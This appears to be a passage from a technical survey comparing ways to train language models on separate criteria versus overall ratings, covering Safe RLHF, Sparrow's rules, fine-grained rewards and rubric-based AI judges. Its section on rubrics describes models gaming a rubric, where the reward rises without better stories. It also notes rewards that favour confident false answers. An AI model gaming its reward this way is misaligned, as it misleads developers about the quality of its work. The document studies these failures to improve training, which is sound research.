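A developer can set a limit on harm and have training determine the weight on harm, instead of choosing that weight directly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Safe RLHF*. Their raters marked each response as safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses to a prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

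The safety labels set the cost model's zero point, which comparisons alone cannot do. For each response $y$, training adds a penalty of $-\log \sigma(s \, C(y))$, where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. This pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe responses below zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead:

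$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the limit. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the limit into a price on harm, so that training maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C] - \tau)$. After each step $t$, the price changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{t+1} = \ln \lambda_t + \alpha \lambda_t \left(\mathbb{E}[C] - \tau\right)$$

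The penalty weight rises when the average harm score exceeds the limit, so training prioritizes avoiding harm more, and falls when the score is below the limit, so helpfulness counts for more. With $\alpha = 0.04$, a penalty weight of 1 and an average harm score 2 points over the limit, the weight rises by about 8% in one step.

A limit on the average is weaker than a floor. Suppose a developer requires an average truthfulness of 0.8 in the vitamin C example. The model can meet this by giving answer A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, because $0.9 \times 2/3 + 0.6 \times 1/3 = 0.8$. Since B is more helpful, training would push the model towards that mixture (ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model). The multiplier would settle at 4/3, where A and B have the same combined score. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness, this gives truthfulness 4/7 of the total weight, the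 point at which the weighted sum switched between the answers. The limit therefore also produces a weight, but one determined during training by the developer's target.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights, using $R - \nu C$ as the reward for seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one property but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. This suggests that adjusting the weight during training helps. It could also mean that none of the seven values was close to the right one, since in theory a limit on $C$ and a well-chosen fixed weight should lead to the same result.

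The developers also had to choose the limit, which they set at 0 for the first round of training and −3 for the next two. A cost of −3 is hard to interpret without studying the cost model. Over the three rounds, unsafe responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, which is now long out of date.

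#### What raters had to ignore

Safe RLHF asked raters to judge helpfulness as if harm didn't matter. Dai and colleagues based their instructions on those Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote for a related dataset in *BeaverTails*. These told raters to leave out "safety and correctness" and ask only whether a response gave the user what they wanted. A detailed, workable plan for a crime therefore counted as more helpful than a vague one. The instructions make sense if another rating covers harm, because marking the plan down for helpfulness too would count the same fault twice.

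However, the second rating covered only some of what the first left out. Ji and colleagues told raters not to consider honesty except where law, morality or personal safety was at stake. In one of their examples, the response to a question about January 6th gives false information about an election in Ukraine, and the correct label is "safe". They also told raters to treat the more persuasive of two similarly helpful answers as the more helpful one. Under these rules, B could beat A on helpfulness and still count as safe, since a false claim about colds may not seem dangerous. The false claim would lower neither rating, so no choice of weights or limits could correct for it.

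The meaning of helpfulness also seems to have changed between training and testing. When Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 evaluate the finished models, "accurate information" came first on its list of criteria for helpfulness.

In Dai and colleagues' project, raters agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. This supports separate ratings. But in Ji and colleagues' larger dataset, agreement was only 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, close to the 61.65% for overall preference. The two datasets contain different responses, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Dai and colleagues also noticed in early discussions that raters could find it hard to separate the two properties, and wrote guides with examples to help them.

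A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The experiment changed both the ratings and the method of combining them, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the benefit.

#### Later versions

Researchers have since developed this approach, mainly by strengthening the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a response safe only if its own cost is zero or less. An acceptable average doesn't guarantee that every response is safe by this standard. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −3.1, which meets even the stricter limit of −3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model will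 meet the limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, as its full title indicates.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that accept images. Annotators focused on different parts of an image and labelled its safety inconsistently, so the researchers added grades of minor, moderate and severe harm. They report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

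Two papers differ in when they apply the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates a response, without changing the trained model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to keep the model within the limit during training as well, including the altered versions that researchers run to collect feedback. Its method still needs people to judge whether responses are safe in absolute terms.

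### Weights that depend on the request

Fixed weights treat a question about a drug dose like a request for a limerick. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced a reward model called ArmoRM that chooses the weights after reading the prompt. It predicts scores on 19 criteria, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small "gating" network assigns each criterion a weight $g_i(x)$ for the prompt $x$. The weights are never negative and add up to one:

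$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\left[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\right]$$

The term in $\lambda_i$ corrects for length. Most scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted just enough of the verbosity score from each criterion's score to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. This prevents long answers from winning through length alone, though it may also penalize answers that are long because they are thorough.

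The gating network might weight truthfulness at 0.7 for the vitamin C question, giving A the higher reward, and weight helpfulness at 0.7 for a request to brainstorm slogans for an orange juice stand. An examiner who judges the whole response adjusts in a similar way, but ArmoRM records the weights it used.

The weights come from overall judgements. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network to predict which response people had preferred in ten sets of comparisons. If those people gave too little weight to factual errors in medical answers, the network would learn to do the same. ArmoRM therefore makes people's trade-offs easier to see, but it doesn't show that they are good.

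In 2024, a reward model that changes the weights on its separate scores got 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The ordinary reward model it was built from scored 83.6. The newer model was also trained on additional data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the weights.

### A separate model for each set of weights

A developer can also train several models, each with different weights on the criteria, and let users choose among them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. Ideally, the models form what economists call a Pareto front, in which no model could improve on one criterion without getting worse on another.

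Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), the technique Ali and colleagues used, to several criteria. They pick one criterion $k$ for which they have comparisons and train reward models for the others. For each pair with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the language model's penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - m\right]\right)$$

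where $m$ is the preferred response's weighted lead on all the other criteria. If raters prefer A for truthfulness but A is less helpful, $m$ is negative and training pushes less strongly towards A.

The finished model should reflect the weighted sum. With the scores used earlier, equal weights put B ahead by 0.05, while weights of 0.7 and 0.3 put A ahead by 0.09. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model trained with equal weights would favour B by about 1.6 to one, and the model trained with unequal weights would favour A by about 2.5 to one.

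Zhou and colleagues tested the method on safety and on answering questions from reference texts. They report that it did at least as well as reinforcement learning with weighted rewards, using a third of the computation. Offering several models accommodates people who want different things, but someone still has to decide which ones to offer. A developer probably wouldn't want users to choose a model trained with no weight on harmlessness.

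### Whether the parts add up to the whole

If an overall judgement is roughly the sum of its parts, separate ratings lose little information. Judgements of speech fit this idea well. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), native Japanese speakers heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. They chose the better version overall, then compared the two on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with ties allowed.

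For each of five dimensions, the researchers subtracted the share of votes for one version from the share for the other, then added the results with equal weights. The sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons. A more flexible model with fitted weights did no better, at 92.1%. With Spanish recordings, the equal-weight sum predicted 82.6% of the choices.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people are good at identifying which factors matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them. Putting the factors on a common scale and adding them with equal weights often predicts outcomes about as well as using fitted weights. This is because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data, especially in small samples, and modest changes to the weights often barely change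 the ranking.

The ranking is most stable when the factors tend to agree. For two scores with equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between an equal-weight sum and one that gives the first score a weight of $w$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho}}{\sqrt{2\left[(1-\rho)\left(w^2 + (1-w)^2\right) + \rho\right]}}$$

With $w = 0.7$, this is 0.97 when $\rho$ is 0.5, but only 0.64 when $\rho$ is −0.8. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default when truthful answers also tend to be helpful, but they are riskier when truthfulness and helpfulness conflict, as they do for A and B.

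High accuracy in predicting raters' choices can hide poorly chosen weights. Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs, one answer is both more truthful and more helpful, and raters prefer it. Any positive weights on the two criteria will predict those 90 choices. The criteria conflict in the other ten pairs, and a developer could get all ten wrong and still report 90% accuracy.

The speech results have a further weakness, because listeners chose an overall winner before they judged the dimensions. Someone who had just preferred one version may have judged its timing or emotion more favorably, which would make the sum of the dimensions match the overall choice more closely. The sum also used the votes of the same people whose choices it predicted. Huo and colleagues say the result doesn't show that listeners reach their overall choice by adding up the dimensions, or that the five dimensions cover everything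 that matters.

Even if the weights predicted the raters' preferences perfectly, this would show only that they match the raters' own weights. If raters let B's confident style outweigh its false claim, the weights that best predict their preferences will reproduce that mistake. Dawes could compare his sums with outcomes that didn't depend on the judges' opinions, such as how well students later did. A developer can do something similar for truthfulness by having experts check the facts in pairs like A and B, where the criteria conflict. Even after the experts establish that B is wrong about colds, they can't establish how much helpfulness would make up for the error.

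## What models learn from separate criteria and from overall ratings

Even a formula that predicts raters' choices perfectly doesn't show which kind of rating trains a better model. A fair test would have the same people give both kinds of rating to the same responses in the same amount of time. Developers would then train one model on each set of ratings, and other people would judge the results. Dai and colleagues came fairly close with Safe RLHF, but they changed both the ratings and the method of combining them. Other experiments stop after training the reward model, keep an overall rating beside the separate ones, or replace human raters with AI judges.

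### Marking errors or choosing the better answer

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of feedback from one group of crowdworkers. They call their method Fine-Grained RLHF. The model was T5-large, which is very small by current standards. It used Wikipedia passages to answer ambiguous factual questions, such as when the Rams, an American football team, moved to St Louis.

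Workers giving separate feedback read one answer to each question and marked three types of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that the passages contradicted or didn't support
- missing information

They then corrected the answer. Workers giving overall feedback compared four answers to the same question in all six possible pairs, with ties allowed. Their instructions were to consider every error they could find, so they had more guidance than someone asked only which answer is better.

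Separate feedback took about six minutes per question, as did comparisons. In that time, annotators marked one answer in detail in the first task but made six comparisons in the second.

Wu and colleagues measured agreement by having two workers mark the same 300 examples. The workers agreed about relevance for 83% of the sentence parts, about facts for 92% of the sentences, and about completeness for 85% of the answers. The researchers say that agreement was higher for these error types than for pairwise choices because the error types had more concrete definitions, but they give no figure for the pairwise choices.

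These percentages include agreement by chance. Workers called 75% of the answers incomplete, so two people marking answers at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. About half the sentence parts in the training data had a relevance error, which puts chance agreement on relevance at about 50%. The 83% agreement on relevance is therefore further above chance than the 85% on completeness. Chance agreement is also lower when people can choose either answer or a tie, which may explain some of the lower agreement on pairwise choices.

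#### Rewards for each sentence

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each type of error. The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it does. The factuality model does the same for whole sentences, and the completeness model scores the entire answer. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the total is

$$R = 0.3\sum_{\text{parts}} r_{\text{rel}} + 0.5\sum_{\text{sentences}} r_{\text{fact}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{comp}}$$

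The model receives each reward at the end of the text it concerns, so it loses 0.5 right after a false sentence. A model trained on overall preferences receives one number at the end of the answer and has to learn from many such numbers which sentences were at fault.

Suppose answer A about vitamin C has five true sentences, and answer B has ten sentences, one of them false. A scores $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ for factuality, while B scores $9 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = 4.0$. B scores higher because each true sentence adds to the total. Training would still push the model to drop B's false sentence, since that would raise the total to 4.5. But a developer who used the total to choose between A and B would choose the answer with the false claim.

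#### Better on the criteria, similar overall

The crowdworkers then judged answers to 200 new questions. The model trained on separate feedback made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences, and fewer errors of relevance. Preference training had also reduced factual errors, but it had made the answers more irrelevant or repetitive than those of the starting model. The workers compared the two trained models directly on completeness and overall quality:

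| Model trained on separate feedback was | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| On completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| On overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The difference in completeness is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in overall quality, 61 wins against 49, could easily be. So the model trained on separate feedback was better by the criteria it was trained on and about as good by overall judgement, which it wasn't trained on. A developer who cares about factual accuracy in particular would still prefer it.

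However, the preference-trained model was a weak baseline. Its reward model picked the answer that workers preferred only 57.2% of the time, not much better than guessing. Wu and colleagues contrast this with 70.9% for the completeness model and suggest that overall judgements are more ambiguous. But they built the completeness model's pairs automatically, not from human choices, by checking how well each answer covered the passage sentences that appeared in a worker's corrected version. Such labels are more consistent than human choices, so they should be easier to predict.

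#### How much came from knowing where the errors were

Separate feedback also marked where each error was, which could have helped even with a single criterion. Wu and colleagues measured how much this helps in a second experiment, on toxic language. They scored GPT-2's output with Perspective, an automated toxicity detector trained on human labels. In one version of the training they scored the whole response, and in the other they scored each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far.

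Let $P_j$ be the toxicity of the first $j$ sentences out of $n$. The sentence rewards add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(P_{j-1} - P_j\right) = P_0 - P_n$$

The reward for the whole response is $1 - P_n$. The two totals differ only by a constant, so both versions reward the same thing and only the timing differs. Training on whole responses lowered toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and training on sentences lowered it to 0.081. (The researchers also used a weaker drift penalty for the sentence version, after tuning each version separately, which may account for part of the difference.)

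Toxicity was the only criterion in this experiment, so the improvement came from more frequent feedback. The question-answering experiment changed both the criteria and the frequency, and some of its benefit probably also came from more frequent feedback. A developer could get that part of the benefit by asking raters for an overall rating of each sentence.

#### What happens when a criterion is missing

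Wu and colleagues also retrained the question-answering model with one reward removed at a time. The scores below come from their own reward models, which makes them less reliable than human judgements, but the changes are large:

| Rewards used in training | Text judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
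| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. This kept its sentences fairly accurate and its answers complete, but made the information people wanted hard to find. When the factuality reward was removed instead, the model answered directly but ignored the passages and made things up. It became less factual than before training.

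This is a practical version of Sadler's argument about merits that nobody listed. Training on the listed criteria may make a model worse on one that was left out. Workers choosing between whole answers could at least notice a false statement, and preference training did make the model more factual without a factuality score.

The criteria also conflict when all three are present. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the average answer length from 110 to 75 and the share of sentences judged factual from 86% to 76%. Someone who raised that weight to make answers more concise might not expect them to become less accurate.

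### Rules alongside an overall preference

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used both separate criteria and an overall rating in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They built Sparrow, a DeepMind system that answered questions and could search the web. In one task, raters chose the best of several responses. In the other, they saw one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether they had succeeded.

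One reward model predicted the preferences and another predicted whether a response broke each rule. The training reward was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, after all the scores were put on a common scale. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where raters tried to make it do so.

In a simplified version without web search, training on preferences alone made people like the responses much more but also made the model break more rules. Adding the rule reward reduced the violations, and people still preferred the trained model to the original. This is good evidence that overall preferences miss some faults that raters can identify when asked about them. The comparison doesn't show how a model trained only on rules would have done, and a model would break very few rules if it always replied "I can't answer that."

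The rules didn't all help equally. Sparrow showed no improvement on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these topics to protect raters' wellbeing. They also suspect that web searches made some violations look acceptable, because Sparrow often found convincing pages to support medical answers. Many people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rules, so they may have rewarded responses that broke them.

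#### Evidence and truth

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer both plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. An untrained version that always searched reached 61%, and one that chose when to search reached 70%. The preference reward model was also trained on these support judgements, so even Sparrow's "overall" reward included a narrower criterion.

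An answer can be supported by its source and still be false, as the supplement seller's page about vitamin C shows. Some of the researchers separately fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and found about 80% of its factual answers true or mostly true. That is close to the share of answers that were supported, but the two figures come from different conversations, so they don't show whether the supported answers were the true ones.

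#### One general rule or several specific ones

Glaese and colleagues also tested directly whether narrower questions work better. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to break a specific rule or to make the model say anything harmful. Other raters then checked all the conversations against the specific rules and a general rule prohibiting harmful statements.

| | Specific rules | General rule |
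|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Classifier accuracy, all training data | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Classifier accuracy, half the training data | 0.81 | 0.69 |

To measure agreement, the researchers combined the answers on specific rules into a single verdict on whether the model had broken any of them. Raters agreed on that verdict more often than on general harm. But no rater checked more than five rules per conversation, so each verdict probably pooled several people's answers, and that pooling could itself have raised the agreement.

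The accuracy figures measure how often a classifier ranks a conversation with a violation above one without, so random guessing would give 0.5. Knowing which rule each conversation broke seems to have made the training data much more useful. But the rule-specific classifier also had a different design, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The general rule's one clear advantage was that it covered harms the specific rules didn't. At least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted it contained such harms, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. A developer could therefore train on specific rules and keep asking a general question to find out which rules are missing.

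#### What a rating of one response can't detect

Some faults appear only across many responses. A system might never insult women scientists yet rarely mention any when asked about famous scientists. No single answer would break a rule against stereotypes, and rating each response overall wouldn't reveal the pattern either. Sparrow had such a rule, but training increased its bias on some tests. On one set of ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, its average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

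### When an overall rating trained the better reward model

Separate criteria did worse in a test with images. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, used about 5,000 computer-generated images that people had scored from 1 to 4 for how well they suited a request. They trained one reward model to predict the average score directly. Other models first predicted up to 12 attributes and then combined them into an overall score. The attributes included whether an image was distorted, photorealistic or bright, and whether it contained the requested objects.

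The direct model predicted people's scores better than the model that added attribute ratings. It was also far cheaper, assuming, as the researchers did, that each attribute costs as much to rate as overall satisfaction.

The reason may be that the second kind of model can use only what its attributes record. If people liked an image for its humour and the list covered only brightness and distortion, the model could not account for that. Collins and colleagues also point out that no person rated the attributes. An AI model scored the visual ones and an automated system checked the images against the requests, so errors in those scores could explain the result. The test also measured success by how well each model predicted an overall rating, which favours training on overall ratings, so it can't show whether separate scores would help a developer who cares about one attribute.

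The disadvantage disappeared when people compared new images that the two reward models had selected. People preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the other model's 24.9%, and were unsure in about half the cases. They were unsure even more often about most single attributes, and answered "unsure" 98.6% of the time when asked which image was funnier.

The same test casts doubt on the assumption that judging eight attributes takes eight times as long as judging overall preference. An overall judgement took 52.7 seconds on average. Judging distortion took 56.1 seconds, but the other seven attributes took only 13 to 24 seconds each. Judging all eight would take about 186 seconds, or 3.5 times as long as an overall judgement.

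#### When the right criteria are known

Collins and colleagues then made up a definition of a good image, so they knew exactly which attributes mattered. They labelled each image good or bad using a short series of tests for whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes predicted the labels better than one trained on the labels alone. Adding the other attributes made little difference, but using only those others made the predictions much worse.

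Separate ratings can therefore be more informative when the developer has chosen the right criteria, but developers rarely know in advance whether they have. Truthfulness may be an exception, because a developer who wants factual answers has already decided that truth matters and doesn't need to discover whether it explains people's preferences.

#### Five scores or one

For text, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made a closer comparison using human ratings throughout. Raters scored each response on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better of two responses, said by how much, and explained why. The researchers, mostly at Nvidia, trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench:

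| Ratings used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores for all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The four extra attributes didn't help, but the first two rows are too close to separate with confidence, because on 2,985 test cases chance alone could shift a score of about 93 by roughly half a point. The five-attribute model did better on the subset that requires fine distinctions between responses (85.5 against 84.2) and slightly worse on the other three. Combining its five scores into a single number also required weights, and different weights might have changed the result.

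Scores and choices worked about equally well once the researchers used the strength of each choice, and the best simple approach used both. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so the choices added information missing from the scores. In JudgmentBench, by contrast, choices had a large advantage, but the two methods also used different questions.

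However, raters always scored the attributes before choosing. Someone who had just marked an answer down for correctness would probably remember that when choosing, so these choices were more considered than a quick vote between two answers. Before training, Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and excluded pairs on which raters still differed widely, which raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843. This filtering makes the data cleaner, but it may also remove the cases in which people hold different standards.

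The written explanations didn't improve the reward models. Models trained to explain a choice before making it scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for similar models trained only to name the better response. Raters' reasons may still help a developer find out what a rating measures.

### Rubrics with AI judges

Since 2025, much of the work on separate criteria has used rubrics, with language models instead of human raters. In Rubrics as Rewards, a method by Gunjal and colleagues, a judge model takes a question, a response and a list of criteria, and returns a score used as the reward. The criteria can differ for each question. A rubric for the vitamin C question might include whether the response says that supplements don't prevent colds for most people, and whether it mentions their small effect on how long colds last.

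Motwani and colleagues used this method as a baseline for Rubric Curriculum RL, which introduces criteria gradually and compares responses instead of scoring them. Their results for short stories make it possible to see what each change contributed. The figures show how often GPT-5.2 preferred a trained model's story to one by the starting model:

| | Judge gives scores | Judge compares responses |
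|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria introduced gradually | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing responses. Introducing criteria gradually made little difference by itself, and differences of a few percentage points could be noise, since each evaluation used 40 pairs of stories judged seven times. On another writing test, which scores stories on 18 criteria, comparing responses with all the criteria present from the start scored highest, at 82.0, compared with 80.9 for the full method.

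Introducing criteria gradually mattered more for health questions. With a judge that gave scores, it raised the improvement over the starting model from 8.3% to 13.4%. Rubrics written for each question produced a 13.5% improvement, so 13 general criteria, introduced gradually, did about as well as tailored ones.

People took part only in the final evaluation. Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. This shows that training improved the stories, but not that training with rubrics works better than training on overall judgements, because all the trained models in these comparisons used rubrics.

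#### How models game a rubric

A model games a rubric when it earns more points without producing better responses. Motwani and colleagues saw this with the fixed rubric for stories. The training reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. Some stories became repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages. The judge gave these stories high scores even though it had the full list of criteria.

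Comparisons make one kind of gaming harder. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt and the judge gives all of them full marks. With identical rewards, there is nothing further to learn. If the judge instead compares every pair, each response's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats:

$$R_i = \frac{\text{number of wins}}{7}$$

The eight rewards always average one half, however good the responses are, so the judge keeps distinguishing between them.

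That is useful for plot or character, where a story can nearly always improve, but it could cause trouble for truthfulness. If all eight answers about vitamin C are accurate, a judge who must choose the more truthful one in each pair may pick the one that sounds more authoritative. Training on those truthfulness judgments would then reward sounding confident. Allowing ties, or scoring truthfulness on a fixed scale, would avoid this.

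Introducing criteria gradually also has a drawback, because the early ones lose weight as others are added. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and all the earlier ones share the other half equally. With 13 criteria, one introduced at the start ends up with only $0.5/12$, or about 4%, of the total, which is less than a developer would want for truthfulness.

#### Rubrics made from overall choices

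*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a way to get criteria from overall preferences. An AI model that can process images takes two images and a record of which one people preferred, then writes criteria that would explain the choice. The method then checks whether a judge using those criteria picks the same image. If not, the model revises or discards them. Finally, it merges the criteria that pass into a single rubric.

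These rubrics made AI judges agree with human preferences more often, by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points across three judges and four tests. They also made the judges' choices depend less on which image came first. Without a rubric, the gap between the two orders was 30 to 35 points. Rubrics based on human preferences cut it to about 10 points.

When the researchers used the rubrics to train an image generator, its score on a test of whether images match their descriptions rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Those figures compare the model before and after training, so training on the same judge's choices without a rubric might have produced much of the gain. The training also used one overall verdict per comparison rather than separate scores. The judge considered the criteria and then chose the better image, much as Stiennon and colleagues' raters considered six dimensions before choosing a summary.

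A rubric made this way also inherits the faults of the original choices. If people preferred answer B for its confident style, a model asked to explain their choice might write a criterion that rewards clear and authoritative explanations. That criterion would pass the check, because the judge would also choose B when using it.

#### Who decides whether a response meets a criterion

Replacing human raters with an AI judge makes separate ratings cheap enough to collect by the thousand, but the model then learns the judge's interpretation of each criterion. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further and trained small judges to imitate a larger one. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labeled whether responses met each criterion. A simple classifier then learned to predict those labels from the internal activity of a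 1.7-billion-parameter model.

When this small judge supplied the reward for science questions, the trained model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. An ordinary judge with 8 billion parameters, which wrote out its verdicts, raised the score to 0.594 and took more than ten times as long. The small judge had been trained to match GPT-4o's verdicts and the larger one had not, so the better result doesn't mean that the small judge understood science better.

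Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgement on 100 responses from a second, general-purpose dataset. Agreement was 90.9%, with more important criteria given more weight. Most disagreements concerned completeness, specificity and clarity, and fewer concerned factual requirements and explicit constraints. This fits the evidence from human raters that a narrower criterion helps most when someone can check whether a response meets it. An AI judge faces much the same uncertainty as a person does when applying a rubric item such as "is clearly written".

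### The training studies compared

| Study | Criteria | Who rated | What was compared | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, answers to questions | Relevance, facts, completeness | Crowdworkers | Three error rewards or one preference reward | Fewer errors; overall quality similar | Separate feedback also located the errors |
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | Toxicity only | Automated detector | Reward per sentence or per response | Toxicity of 0.081 or 0.130 | Different drift penalties; only one criterion |
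| Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness | People | Separate ratings with a limit on harm, or overall preference | Harmlessness improved much more with separate ratings | Method of combining ratings also changed |
| Glaese and colleagues | 23 rules | People | Preference with or without rules | Fewer violations with rules | Rules supplemented the overall rating |
| Collins and colleagues, human scores | Up to 12 image attributes | People overall; AI for attributes | Direct prediction or prediction through attributes | Direct prediction better | AI attribute scores; overall rating as the target |
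| Collins and colleagues, invented target | Three known attributes | AI | Same as above | Attributes better | Researchers chose the attributes that defined the target |
| Wang and colleagues | Five attributes | People | Five scores or helpfulness alone | 92.4 or 93.0 on RewardBench | Result may depend on the weights |
| Motwani and colleagues, stories | Story criteria | The starting model | Gradual comparisons or fixed rubric scores | Win rate of 73.9% or 57.5% | No model trained on an overall rating |
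| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Criteria inferred from preferences | AI | Trained model or starting model | 0.80 or 0.66 on matching descriptions | Any training on the judge's choices might help |
| Xie and colleagues | Criteria written for each question | AI | Small trained judge or larger untrained judge | Rubric score of 0.643 or 0.594 | Tests judges, not kinds of rating |
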